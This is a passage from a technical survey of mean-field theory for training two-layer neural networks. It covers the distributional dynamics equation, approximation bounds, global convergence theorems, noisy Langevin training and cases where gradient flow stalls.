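θᵢ ← θᵢ + 2ε(y − f(x))∇h(x; θᵢ).

The ordinary gradient carries a factor 1/m, and this update multiplies it by m so that the neurons' speed does not depend on the width. The average step is −2ε∇Ψ(θᵢ; ρ). Let t = kε be the time after k steps. As m grows and ε shrinks, the distribution of neurons follows

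∂ρ/∂t = 2∇·(ρ∇Ψ(θ; ρ)).

This equation describes a fluid whose particles move with velocity −2∇Ψ, where Ψ depends on the particles' positions and so changes as they move. Mei and colleagues call it distributional dynamics. Equivalently, over a short time τ the distribution moves to the ρ′ that minimises R(ρ′) + W₂(ρ′, ρ)²/(2τ), where W₂² is the smallest average squared distance that neurons must travel to turn ρ into ρ′. The risk never increases along a solution.

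The equation is also easier to analyse than the original network. If the data distribution is unchanged by any rotation, ρ can have that symmetry too, which no finite set of neurons can.

Their approximation theorem assumes that the labels and the neuron output h are bounded, that the gradient of h has light tails, and that the gradients of V and U are bounded and change smoothly. The neurons start independently from some ρ₀. Then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−z²), every step up to time T satisfies

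|L(θ) − R(ρₜ)| ≤ C·e^(CT)·√max(1/m, ε)·(√(D + log(m/ε)) + z).

With D = 100 parameters per neuron, m = 10⁴, ε = 10⁻⁴ and z = 2, the probability is 98%. The square root in front is 0.01 and the bracket is 10.9 + 2, so the error is 0.13 before the factor C·e^(CT). For comparison, a network that always outputs 0 has risk 1 when the labels are ±1. The theorem does not give a value for C, so the table uses C = 1 for illustration.

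| Width m | Step size ε | Steps per unit of time | Bound at T = 1 | Bound at T = 3 | Bound at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁴ | 0.35 | 2.6 | 19 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁶ | 0.036 | 0.27 | 2.0 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁸ | 0.0037 | 0.027 | 0.20 |

Using a hundred times more neurons and steps a hundred times smaller cuts the error bound about tenfold, but each extra unit of training time multiplies it by e^C, where C is a constant. To keep the bound useful up to time T, the width m has to grow like e^(2CT), so the guarantee covers times only up to about log(m)/(2C). Mei and colleagues do not expect to remove the exponential in general, because their assumptions allow unstable cases, in which small differences between the network and the mean-field equation grow exponentially.

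Later papers improved both parts of the bound. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2019) removes the dependence on D, so the required width depends only on how regular the data are. It also allows training to change the output weights, which the first theorem excludes because a growing aᵢ makes h unbounded. It still requires a bounded σ, so the theorem does not cover the ReLU.

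*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) lists two recent advances on the time factor for training without noise. One bound grows only polynomially with time but assumes stability and local strong convexity, which neural networks may not have. The other, by Glasgow and Bruna, does not grow with time but assumes that the infinitely wide network converges.

### A law of large numbers

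Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, derived the same equation in May with a different proof. They assume a bounded, twice differentiable σ, data with finite fourth moments, and initial output weights with exponentially small tails. They do not assume that the gradients are bounded or globally Lipschitz (having a bounded rate of change), so the output weights can be trained. Their theorem shows that the distribution of neurons converges in probability to the solution of the equation on any fixed time interval, but it gives no rate.

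Their step size shrinks as 1/m, where m is the width, so a unit of time takes m steps and wider networks need more examples. In the bound of Mei and colleagues, the step size ε can stay fixed as m grows if it is well below 1/D, so the number of examples does not depend on the width.

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos also proved propagation of chaos, a term from the physics of interacting particles. It means that any fixed number of neurons become independent of each other as the width grows, because each responds only to the average of all the others. They trained networks with 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 hidden neurons on MNIST and plotted the distribution of the weights connecting the hidden layer to the output. The histograms for the three largest widths were nearly identical, which supports the claim that the distribution has a limit but does not show that the limit is a good solution.

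### Telling two Gaussians apart

Mei and colleagues proved that training succeeds on data simple enough for them to solve the equation. They stressed that these examples are not realistic. In the first, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1 + Δ or 1 − Δ in every direction, depending on the label. No linear function of the input can separate the two classes. The network has no biases, its output weights are 1, and its activation is −2.5 below 0.5, 7.5 above 1.5 and linear in between.

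If the starting distribution is the same in all directions, it stays so, and only the distribution of the neurons' lengths r = ‖w‖ matters. In high dimension, the network gives nearly the same output to every example of a class, and the risk becomes

½(1 − avg q₊)² + ½(1 + avg q₋)², with q±(r) = E[σ((1 ± Δ)rG)],

where G is a standard normal variable and "avg" is the average over the neurons. For Δ up to about 0.47, the best choice is to give all neurons the same length. At Δ = 0.47 a length of about 1.75 makes the outputs exactly 1 and −1, and the risk is 0. At Δ = 0.2 the classes are harder to tell apart and the lowest possible risk is about 0.34. Above 0.47 it is better to mix different lengths.

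The theorem requires the distribution of starting lengths to have a bounded density and a risk below 1 in the high-dimensional limit. For any target accuracy η, stochastic gradient descent then comes within η of the lowest possible population risk with high probability, provided that the dimension d is large enough, the width m is at least C₀d and the step size is at most 1/(C₀d). At the largest allowed step size, the number of examples needed is proportional to d, whatever the width. The proof does not establish how the training time depends on η, and it gives no numbers for C₀ or for how large d must be.

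In a second theorem, the two classes differ only within a subspace whose dimension is a fixed fraction of d. The network must find this subspace during training. Again, a width of order d and a number of examples of order d are enough.

The experiments used networks with 800 neurons and a single run in each setting. For d = 40 and Δ = 0.8, the histograms of neuron lengths after 1,000, 4 million and 10 million steps closely matched the solution of the mean-field equation. Mei and colleagues also trained a ReLU network, including its output weights and biases, on the subspace problem with d = 320 and a 60-dimensional subspace, a case that no theorem in the paper covers. The risk became very small after long flat stretches, and the equation tracked it well for about the first million steps. The width was only 2.5 times the input dimension, so the approximation can work at much smaller widths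 than the bound suggests.

### A trap that no width removes

With a slightly different activation, training can fail on the same problem. The new σ is −2.5 for negative inputs, dips to −4 at 0.5, then climbs to 7.5 at 1.5 and stays there. With Δ = 0.5, d = 320 and 800 neurons, Mei and colleagues drew the starting weights from a Gaussian with variance κ²/d per coordinate, so every neuron started with length close to κ. The risk fell to a small value when κ was 0.4, but when κ was 0.1 all the neurons shrank to almost zero length and the network classified no better than chance.

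This follows from the risk formula above. When all weights are zero, the network outputs −2.5 on every example, and the risk is ½·3.5² + ½·1.5² = 7.25. Reducing the risk requires a higher output on both classes, but the activation slopes downwards just above zero, so slightly lengthening the neurons lowers both outputs and raises the risk. For neurons of equal length r, the risk in high dimension rises until r is about 0.2 and then falls. The two starting scales, 0.1 and 0.4, lie on opposite sides of this peak.

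The zero-weight network is a strict local minimum of the population risk at every width, so claims (a) and (b) both fail for this activation with fixed output weights, even though the risk is convex in ρ. Extra neurons don't help, because they all start on the same side of the ridge.

To find the example, Mei and colleagues used a stability theorem for distributions that put all neurons at one point. If that point is a fixed point and the Hessian of Ψ there has only positive eigenvalues, any distribution that starts close enough converges to it exponentially fast. The theorem assumes smooth functions, but the activation has a kink at zero, so the theorem guided the design without proving the outcome. A companion theorem shows that, under some further conditions, a distribution that starts with a bounded density cannot converge to a fixed point that has a lump of neurons where the Hessian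 has a negative eigenvalue.

### Training the output weights

In that example the output weights stayed at 1. In *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018) gave an argument for global convergence that depends on training the output weights. They restricted each neuron's hidden weights w to a closed, bounded set without edges, such as a sphere. For a neuron with output weight a, Ψ = a·Γ(w), where Γ(w) = −E[(y − f(x))σ(w·x)].

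1. The derivative of Ψ with respect to the output weight a is Γ(w), so at a fixed point Γ is zero wherever there are neurons.
2. If the neurons cover the whole set of hidden weights, Γ is zero everywhere. The error y − f is then uncorrelated with every possible neuron. They assume that the neurons are rich enough for this to imply zero error, and that the network can represent the target.
3. Neurons that cover the whole set at the start still cover it at any finite time. They could abandon some region only in the limit of infinite time.
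4. Suppose they did abandon a region where Γ is positive in the limit. Near the highest point of Γ in that region, each neuron's output weight decreases steadily until it is negative. From then on, the neuron moves uphill on Γ, towards the peak. Some neurons therefore stay, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works with signs reversed where Γ is negative.

The conclusion assumes that the distribution of neurons converges as time goes to infinity. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden cannot rule out that some output weights grow forever, and they suggest penalizing the weights to prevent this. They also describe their derivations as formal asymptotic arguments that they expect others can make rigorous.

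The papers also estimate the error at finite width. At a fixed time, the output of a network of width m differs from the infinite-width output by about 1/√m, the usual sampling error from random initialization. Under gradient flow, this error shrinks during training if the final distribution still covers all possible hidden weights, because the neurons' deviations offset each other. After a time somewhat longer than log m, the error is about 1/m. For 10,000 neurons, it falls from about 0.01 to about 0.0001.

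In stochastic gradient descent, small batches limit this gain. If the batch size is m^(2α) with α below 1, the error settles at about m^(−α), and batches larger than m² bring no further improvement.

Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden tested how the error scales with width on a function from physics, the energy of a system of continuous spins that interact in groups of three, in up to 25 dimensions. The error decreased with width as predicted for both radial basis functions and sigmoid neurons.

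### Adding noise

Noise removes the need for conditions on coverage. Mei and colleagues modified the training step to

θᵢ ← (1 − 2λε)θᵢ + 2ε(y − f(x))∇h(x; θᵢ) + √(2ε/β)·gᵢ,

where λ sets the strength of weight decay, gᵢ is a fresh standard Gaussian vector, and a larger β means less noise. The limiting equation gains a diffusion term, (2/β)Δρ, where Δ is the Laplacian. Its solutions decrease the free energy

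F(ρ) = ½R(ρ) + (λ/2)∫‖θ‖² dρ + (1/β)∫ρ log ρ dθ.

The last term penalises distributions that concentrate on a few points. Along a solution, F decreases at the rate

2∫‖∇(Ψ(θ; ρ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (1/β) log ρ)‖² ρ dθ,

so training stops only when the expression inside the gradient is constant wherever there are neurons. Diffusion spreads neurons over the whole weight space, so the expression must be constant everywhere. This makes

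ρ\*(θ) ∝ exp(−β[Ψ(θ; ρ\*) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²]).

The added term makes F strictly convex, so only one distribution satisfies this equation, and it is the global minimum of F. Without noise, a bad fixed point can persist because there are no neurons where Ψ is lower, but noise always keeps some there.

Their theorem covers bounded neurons and potentials V and U with four bounded derivatives. If β is at least a constant times D, noisy stochastic gradient descent reaches a risk within η of the lowest value of the penalised risk R(ρ) + λ∫‖θ‖² dρ. Because this bound is relative to the penalised risk, a fixed amount of weight decay can leave the true risk above its minimum. One statement in the main text omits the penalty, but the proof in the supplement includes it.

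The convergence time T depends on the accuracy, the data and D, but not on the width m. The proof suggests that T is at most exponential in D, and Mei and colleagues state that T is constant in some examples and exponential in others. The width must also be at least C₀·e^(C₀T)·D for the equation to describe the network up to time T, so if T is exponential in D, the required width is doubly exponential. For example, if C₀ = 1, D = 100 and T = e^(D/10), which is about 22,000, the required width has more than 9,500 digits. The theorem therefore explains why noise lets training escape bad minima in the infinite-width limit, but it gives no guarantee for a network anyone could build unless T is small.

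### Faster rates for noisy training

Later papers call the noisy equation mean-field Langevin dynamics, and most of them rely on a log-Sobolev inequality. This property of a probability distribution bounds how fast noisy gradient descent converges to that distribution, and a larger constant in the inequality means faster convergence. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022) proves that the free energy converges to its minimum exponentially fast if the distributions exp(−βΨ − …) that arise during training satisfy such an inequality with a common constant, as they do in the setting of Mei and colleagues. *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022) independently proves the same kind of rate and also analyses training in discrete steps.

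The second paper shows where the constant comes from. Weight decay alone gives a Gaussian, whose constant is βλ. Adding a bounded function B to the exponent divides the constant by at most exp(4·max|B|). Here B = βΨ, so if Ψ stays between −1 and 1, the divisor is at most e⁴ ≈ 55 for β = 1 and e⁴⁰ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁷ for β = 10. Since the accuracy guarantee needs β proportional to D, the bound on the training time is again exponential in D. Convergence can be much faster than this worst case.

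Reducing the noise during training can avoid leaving it in the final network. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* proves that if the noise level decreases as α/log t, with α large enough, the risk converges to the minimum of the original, unregularised objective. This schedule is so slow that lowering the noise from α/10 to α/100 requires t to grow from e¹⁰ (about 22,000) to e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³). *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) notes that reducing the noise in this way typically leads to exponential running times.

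Noise has also helped remove the factor e^(CT) from the finite-width error. The same 2026 paper cites a bound of order 1/m that holds for all times. *Uniform-in-N log-Sobolev inequality for the mean-field Langevin dynamics with convex energy* (2024) proves a log-Sobolev inequality for the whole network whose constant does not get worse as neurons are added. The result requires a loss function that is convex, smooth and of bounded slope, and it covers some models with ReLU neurons.

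*Exponential ergodicity of mean-field Langevin dynamics by synchronous coupling* (2025) studies long-time convergence for objectives that need not be convex in ρ. *Sharp propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics, control, and games* (2026) improves the error bound for any k of the m neurons to order k²/m², uniformly in time. This result requires smoother functions than earlier work, and the interaction between neurons must be weak.

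### Training on a fixed data set

Mei and colleagues state their theorems for the population risk, but the proofs require only that each step draws its example independently from one fixed distribution. Sampling with replacement from a training set meets this condition, and L is then the empirical risk L̂. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari note that the risk in their formulas can be either the population or the empirical risk.

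The approximation theorem and the noisy convergence theorem also hold for the empirical risk if the training examples satisfy their assumptions. The theorems about Gaussian data don't carry over, because n fixed points lack the rotational symmetry that the proofs use. Training in practice also usually differs from the model because it goes through a shuffled data set once before repeating any example. One pass through MNIST is 60,000 steps, which at a step size of 10⁻⁴ takes the network to T = 6, and the error bound then includes a factor e^(6C).

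Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden make the same substitution but point out that the error on new data is usually more interesting. Convergence to zero empirical risk does not determine that error.

Even with infinitely many neurons, training on a fixed data set can get stuck at a point that is not a global minimum, as in the three-example sigmoid network from the second section. In the mean-field scaling, that network's spurious minimum has every neuron at a = 1, w = 0 and b = −ln 2. The gradient of Ψ is zero there, so it is a fixed point of the limiting equation. It is not a global minimum, because Ψ is 0 there and −1/270 at a = −1, w = ln 2, b = −ln 2. An initialization that covers all hidden weights puts some neurons near the second point, but if every neuron starts at the first, none reaches the second without noise.

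## When does training without noise reach a global minimum, and when does it stall?

Neurons that all start at the same bad point can stay there, however many there are. Chizat and Bach proved in 2018 that gradient flow on an infinitely wide network converges to a global minimum if the neurons start out covering every direction, each neuron's output scales with its weights in a regular way, and the flow converges at all. The theorem needs no noise and applies to smooth convex losses, including the squared and logistic losses, but it gives neither a training time nor a sufficient width. Later papers examined what happens when a condition fails. For example, ReLU networks trained on finite datasets can lose their coverage of directions early in training and stop at a poor fit, even with infinitely many neurons.

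### What the theorem assumes

The condition on scaling is called homogeneity. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU neuron a·max(w·x + b, 0) by a positive number s multiplies its output by s², so the neuron is homogeneous of degree two. A sigmoid neuron is homogeneous of degree one in its output weight alone. The previous section's failure example, with an activation that dips before it rises, had neither property because its output weights stayed at 1. Training got stuck even though the Gaussian starting weights covered every direction. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) studies models beyond the homogeneous case.

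For degree two, the starting neurons must separate a small sphere around the origin from a larger one, so that every continuous path from the small sphere to the large one passes through a place where there are neurons. Neurons spread over a whole sphere of intermediate size satisfy this. A finite set of points never separates two spheres, so only an infinitely wide network can satisfy the condition exactly. For the sigmoid, it is enough that all output weights start at zero while the hidden weights and biases cover their whole space.

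Finally, the distribution of neurons ρₜ must converge as t goes to infinity. For degree two, Chizat and Bach require only that the distribution of the neurons' directions, weighted by squared length, converges. They also need a technical regularity condition on the potential Ψ from the previous section, which measures how the risk changes when a few neurons are added at a given point.

Under these assumptions, the limit is a global minimum of the risk. A weaker version of the result holds for finite networks. If their initial neurons approach a suitable spread as m grows, then for every ε there is a width beyond which gradient flow ends within ε of the lowest risk. The proof does not show how large that width is.

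### Why a bad limit is impossible

The proof for degree two goes by contradiction. Suppose the flow converges to a distribution that is not a global minimum.

1. Because Ψ grows with the square of a neuron's length, its slope along the ray through θ is 2Ψ(θ)/‖θ‖. In the limit no neuron moves, so Ψ is zero wherever there are neurons.
2. If Ψ were zero or positive everywhere else, every neuron would sit at the lowest value of Ψ and the limit would be a global minimum. So Ψ is negative in some directions.
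3. Take the cone of directions in which Ψ is below −η at length one, for some small positive η. At the edge of this cone the neurons move inwards, because they move downhill on Ψ, so no neuron leaves it. The regularity condition ensures that some η gives an edge along which the slope is never zero.
4. Inside the cone, each neuron also moves outwards along its ray. Once the network is close enough to its limit, the neuron's length grows at least as fast as e^(ηt).
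5. There are neurons in the cone at every finite time. The flow deforms the starting surface continuously, without tearing it, and cannot push it through the origin, because a neuron's speed is at most proportional to its distance from the origin. The surface therefore still surrounds the origin and meets every ray.
6. The weight of the neurons in the cone grows exponentially, which contradicts convergence.

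Steps 3 and 4 also apply to finite networks. A single neuron in the cone is enough to move training away from a bad point, and infinite width serves only to guarantee that such a neuron exists.

For the sigmoid, the output weight grows linearly instead of exponentially. A further difficulty is that a neuron may have the right hidden weights but an output weight of the wrong sign. Until the sign changes, the hidden weights move up the potential instead of down. Chizat and Bach therefore consider neurons that start close to a lowest point of the potential, where the slope is nearly zero. These neurons move so slowly that their output weight changes sign before they leave the region.

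The initialization prescribed for the sigmoid would also help on the bump loss from the first section, although the theorem does not cover its unbounded parabola. Gradient flow on that loss gets stuck only if v > |w − 1|/√2 at initialization, so a neuron that starts with v = 0 does not get stuck.

### Why the ReLU needs different weights

A ReLU neuron fits the degree-two case only formally, because the derivative of its output with respect to its weights is not continuous. For the neuron a·max(w·x, 0), the derivative with respect to w is ax where w·x is positive and zero elsewhere. Replacing a tiny w by −w swaps these two sets of inputs, so the derivative jumps at w = 0 whenever a is not zero. Because of this jump, Chizat and Bach's gradient flow is not well defined.

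They change the weights but keep the same class of functions. Each neuron gets a fixed sign in place of its output weight, and each hidden weight becomes a signed square, so that the neuron's output is

±max(Σᵢ θᵢ|θᵢ|xᵢ + β|β|, 0),

where β|β| plays the role of the bias. Doubling every θᵢ and β quadruples the output, and the derivative now fades smoothly to zero at the origin. The theorem applies if the inputs have a probability density and finite second moments.

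This training method differs from the usual one, even though the networks can compute the same functions. Under gradient flow, θᵢ changes at a speed proportional to |θᵢ|, so no hidden weight changes sign in finite time. With 100 inputs and a bias, each hidden neuron's weights have 2¹⁰¹ possible sign combinations, and a network of realistic width starts with a tiny fraction of them.

Both applications concern the population risk. The ReLU version assumes that the input distribution has a density, which a finite training set lacks. The sigmoid version assumes that Ψ approaches a smooth function of direction as the hidden weights grow. On a finite training set, Ψ approaches a step function, because a very steep sigmoid jumps from 0 to 1 between examples. The general theorem can cover the empirical risk when the neurons are smooth and homogeneous, as with the quadratic activation and fixed output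 signs.

### Five neurons fail, ten succeed

Chizat and Bach illustrated the theorem by training ReLU networks with two-dimensional weight vectors on Gaussian inputs. A teacher network with four neurons produced the labels, and the student's neurons started on a small sphere around the origin. A student with five neurons did not recover the teacher, but students with 10 and 100 neurons did. Chizat and Bach used the ordinary ReLU weights, which the theorem does not cover, and trained with stochastic gradient descent on small batches.

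Safran and Shamir found no spurious minima for teachers with fewer than six neurons, but their teacher vectors were orthogonal, which four vectors in two dimensions cannot be. In a second example, the task was to locate five spikes in a blurred, noisy signal. Training failed with six particles but succeeded with 10 and with 100. On several synthetic problems with a known number of neurons, gradient descent needed only slightly more neurons than that. Fixing a grid of hidden weights and training only the output weights makes the problem convex, but the number of neurons needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

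### If the flow does not settle

Chizat and Bach assume that the gradient flow converges but do not prove it. Gradient flows can fail to converge even when they stay bounded, and a proof of convergence usually needs an inequality that controls how flat the loss is around its critical points. No general inequality of this kind was available for their problem. They regard failure to converge as unexpected and "in some sense adversarial".

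Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks*, used a weaker assumption and covered the ordinary ReLU. The theorem applies to the population risk with a convex loss of bounded slope, or with the squared loss if the data are bounded. The inputs must not concentrate near lower-dimensional planes, and each neuron must start with a² ≤ ‖w‖² + b². Gradient flow keeps a² − ‖w‖² − b² constant, so a is small whenever w and b are, and training avoids the points where the derivative jumps.

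For a start that covers every direction, Wojtowytsch proved that the risk reaches its lowest possible value if and only if Ψ converges to a single limit. A limit always exists along some sequence of times, so the open question is only whether different sequences have different limits. The argument compares two growth rates. Let N be the average squared length of the neurons. The risk falls at a rate equal to the neurons' average squared speed, which limits how far they can travel, and this gives

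N(t) ≤ 2(N(0) + R(0)·t).

If Ψ converged to anything other than zero, N would grow exponentially, by the argument in steps 3 to 6. With N(0) = R(0) = 1, for example, N is at most 202 at time 100, but growth like e^(0.1t) would take it above 22,000. So zero is the only possible limit, and when Ψ is zero everywhere, no neuron could lower the risk.

This version still relies on a regularity condition. Wojtowytsch proved that the condition holds for two-dimensional inputs and gave evidence that it can fail in eight or more dimensions. Without the condition, the risk reaches its lowest value exactly when Ψ converges to zero, which is harder to verify than convergence to some limit. Nobody has ruled out that Ψ keeps moving between different functions forever.

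The bound on N also limits the speed of training. A network whose weights have grown little cannot approximate a complicated function well, so for general targets the population risk cannot fall faster than t^(−4/(d−2)). With d = 102 inputs, the exponent is −0.04. If the risk falls at exactly this rate, reducing it tenfold requires multiplying the training time by 10²⁵.

### If the neurons lose their coverage

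Step 5 depends on the flow being continuous. With the ReLU and a finite training set, the flow is discontinuous because a neuron's velocity jumps whenever an example switches from active to inactive. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved that training in this setting can stall at any width. Their theorem covers a family of three-example data sets, including one with inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 and labels 1, 0.1 and 1.

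Two ReLU neurons with biases fit these labels exactly, as

max(1.056x + 0.05, 0) + max(−1.056x + 0.05, 0).

The best affine fit is the constant 0.7, with an empirical risk of 0.18. Boursier and Flammarion proved that gradient flow ends at this fit if all weights start small enough. How small they must be does not depend on m, so the result also holds in the limit of infinite width. The starting weights have size λ/√m, the mean-field scaling. Each output weight starts at least as large in absolute value as the length of the vector of its neuron's input weights and bias, so it never changes sign.

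Training goes through the following stages.

1. At first the network outputs almost zero, so the errors equal the labels. Neurons turn at a speed that does not depend on λ, but they need a time proportional to log(1/λ) to grow. With a tiny λ, they finish turning long before they affect the output.
2. Consider a neuron with a positive output weight that is active only on x = 0.9. Its input weight and bias turn towards the direction (0.9, 1). Before they get there the neuron becomes active on the other examples too, since 0.9·(−0.9) + 1 is positive. From then on all three examples pull it, and it turns towards (0, 1), where its output is the same on every input.
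3. Every other positive neuron that responds to at least one example ends up in the same direction. These neurons then grow together as if they were one neuron and settle at the best affine fit.
4. The remaining errors y − f are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3. A positive neuron active only on x = 0.9 would now lower the risk, but none is left there.
5. Neurons with negative output weights cannot help. A negative neuron with input weight w and bias b could lower the risk only if 0.3σ(b − 0.9w) − 0.6σ(b) + 0.3σ(b + 0.9w) were negative, and the convexity of the ReLU rules that out.

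Coverage disappears at the edge of the dead region, the set of neurons that are inactive on every example. Neurons in this region never move, but the pull has full strength just outside it, so neurons there move away immediately and leave a gap. With a smooth activation, the pull would fade to zero at the edge, and some neurons would linger.

The result does not contradict the convergence theorems. Chizat and Bach require a differentiable neuron, and Wojtowytsch requires data that spread over the input space. Starting weights with a² = ‖w‖² + b² for every neuron satisfy both Wojtowytsch's condition and Boursier and Flammarion's, so the outcomes differ only because the training set is finite. Claim (b) still holds for any network with at least three neurons, but gradient flow does not follow the path along which the loss never increases.

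Whether training ends at a local minimum depends on the initial weights. If each output weight begins strictly larger than the norm of the neuron's other weights, no neuron ends at zero and the end point is a local minimum. If the two are equal, some neurons can end at zero, and the end point can then be a saddle.

This failure depends on the activation and the initialization. With leaky ReLU, inactive neurons still receive a small gradient, some neurons change direction arbitrarily slowly, and a sufficiently wide network fits these three examples. It also fits them if the output weights start small enough to change sign. But in an experiment on a more complicated data set, training failed even from such a start. In another experiment, the network ended up equivalent to one with five neurons when fitting the data required eight. Boursier and Flammarion expect such failures in many problems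 with more examples than input dimensions, because the neurons then gather in a number of directions that does not grow with the number of examples.

### More examples, worse fit

More training examples can make this kind of stalling more likely, as Boursier and Flammarion (2024) found in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. They minimize the empirical risk on labels that are a linear function of the input plus noise, yⱼ = β\*·xⱼ + noise. A wide enough network can fit every label, noise included. But they prove that if the number of examples n is at least of order d³ log d and the starting weights are small enough, gradient flow almost always ends at a nearly linear function, whatever the width.

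Early in training, neurons turn towards directions determined by the training set. As n grows, these approach the directions for the whole data distribution, with an error of about √(d log(n)/n). For a linear target, the distribution has only two such directions, roughly β\* and −β\*. Neurons with positive output weights gather around one, and neurons with negative output weights gather around the other. From then on, the network behaves like one with two neurons, and each group fits its own half of the data by least squares.

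The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. The input distribution must be symmetric, with a covariance close to the identity, and no input may be nearly orthogonal to β\*. Output weights must start at least twice as large as the norm of the input weights. Boursier and Flammarion dropped the artificial assumptions in an experiment with 10,000 neurons, five-dimensional Gaussian inputs and stochastic gradient descent. With up to about 3,000 examples, training fitted the data exactly. With more, it stopped close to the least-squares fit, at an only slightly lower training loss. The share of neurons whose cosine similarity with the least-squares direction exceeded 0.9 in absolute value rose from 31% at 500 examples to 91% at 5,000.

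At 5,000 examples the network still had twice as many neurons as examples, so its empirical risk had no spurious valleys, but training did not reach a global minimum.

Stopping early in this sense gave better predictions than reaching the global minimum of the empirical risk. The least-squares fit has an excess population risk of order d/n, which shrinks as the sample grows, whereas fitting the noise reduces accuracy on new data at any sample size.

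Early alignment may not be the only cause of the stall. Boursier and Flammarion cite work by Qiao and colleagues, who attribute similar failures with one-dimensional inputs to large step sizes, which make exact fits unstable. In Boursier and Flammarion's own experiments, however, networks failed to fit the data even with arbitrarily small steps. They saw similar behaviour with a more complex teacher, with the Adam optimiser and with GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. The GeLU result suggests that a smooth activation does not prevent the stall in networks of practical size, even though it preserves coverage in theory.

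### Finite width over long training times

At finite width, training succeeds if a neuron lies in the cone of helpful directions when it is needed, which can be unlikely in high dimension. The directions within 60 degrees of a given vector make up a quarter of all directions in three dimensions, but fewer than one in ten million in 100 dimensions. Relying on random initialization alone would therefore require an enormous width. Gradient flow does better because it also turns neurons towards useful directions, but the theorem does not quantify that effect. As Huang and colleagues point out, mean-field guarantees offer little guidance on how wide a network must be.

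A quantitative guarantee requires the finite network to stay close to the infinite one until training has finished. The bound of Mei and colleagues grows like e^(CT) with the training time T, so it is useful only up to times of order log m. Many problems take much longer. Suppose the labels come from a single teacher neuron, y = σ(w\*·x), in d dimensions. A random starting neuron has an overlap of about 1/√d with w\*. Its pull towards the teacher is proportional to the overlap to the power k\* − 1, where the information exponent k\* is the degree of the lowest non-constant term when σ is expanded in polynomials suited to Gaussian inputs. With d = 100 and k\* = 4, the pull starts out a thousand times weaker than at an overlap of 1, and the loss stays on a long plateau.

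Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, put the training time for such targets at order d^(k\*/2) when k\* is at least 4. For d = 100 and k\* = 4, that is on the order of 10,000 units, and the older bounds then contain a factor of e^(10,000), which makes them meaningless. The paper proves that polynomially many neurons and examples in d are enough for the finite network to follow the infinite one through the plateau and learn the target. This result is for neurons of length one and fixed output weights.

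Their proof pairs each neuron with a twin that moves as the neuron would in the infinitely wide network, and tracks the gap between them. The gap widens while a neuron crosses a region where Ψ curves downwards, but interactions between neurons tend to shrink it. In this problem the widening is tied to the neuron's own speed, which helps limit it. In a flow with one variable, for example, a small gap between two trajectories grows in exact proportion to their speed, so if a neuron speeds up a thousandfold as it leaves the plateau, the gap grows a thousandfold, however long the plateau lasted.

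The same paper's general theorem covers targets with finitely many teacher neurons. It assumes that Ψ curves upwards near each teacher neuron and that, on average, a disturbance to one neuron has little effect on the others. Glasgow and colleagues do not think all their conditions are necessary.

In *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (2026), Glasgow and Bruna removed the need for upward curvature. Let Lₜ be the excess population risk of the infinitely wide network at time t. The curvature that widens the gaps comes from multiplying the network's error by the second derivative of a neuron, so it is at most C√Lₜ for some constant C. Over all of training, the gaps therefore widen by a factor of at most e^(CS), where S is the integral of √Lₜ over time. If S is finite, the bound on the gaps stays finite throughout training.

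If the risk falls like t^(−c), S is finite only when c exceeds 2. When S is also at most of order log d, the squared difference between the outputs of the two networks is at most a polynomial in d times m^(−min(1, c/6)) throughout training. This bound falls as 1/√m at c = 3 and as 1/m at c = 6. Similar bounds cover the error from a finite training set and from finite steps. Reaching a population risk of ε then takes at most polynomially many neurons, examples and steps in d/ε.

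The theorem turns a convergence rate for the infinite network into a guarantee for a finite one, but the rate must be established separately. Glasgow and Bruna tested the rate on synthetic problems and found that it was often fast enough when the target was smooth. Wojtowytsch's speed limit suggests that it cannot be fast enough for all targets. The limit allows a rate faster than t^(−2) only when d is below 4, at least for ReLU networks with trained output weights. In higher dimensions, the theorem's condition can hold only for special targets, such as those a network with moderate weights can represent.

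### Cases with known rates

Gradient descent moves neurons instead of mixing distributions, so the relevant kind of convexity is displacement convexity. A risk is displacement convex if it is convex along the path between any two distributions in which each neuron moves in a straight line from its position in one to its position in the other, with the neurons paired so that they travel as little as possible. If the curvature along these paths is also at least some positive constant, gradient flow converges exponentially fast from any start.

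Most networks lack this property. With a linear activation and one example, x = y = 1, the risk is (1 − f)², where f is the average of aᵢwᵢ. The risk is 0 when all neurons are at (a, w) = (1, 1), when all are at (−1, −1), and when half are at each. But if every neuron moves in a straight line from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), they are all at the origin halfway, where the risk is 1.

Javanmard, Mondelli and Montanari found an exception in 2019. Their neurons are narrow bumps whose positions are trained, and the target is a concave function on a convex region. In the limit of infinitely many neurons and vanishing bump width, the target's concavity makes the risk displacement convex, and training converges exponentially. The argument therefore does not extend to general targets.

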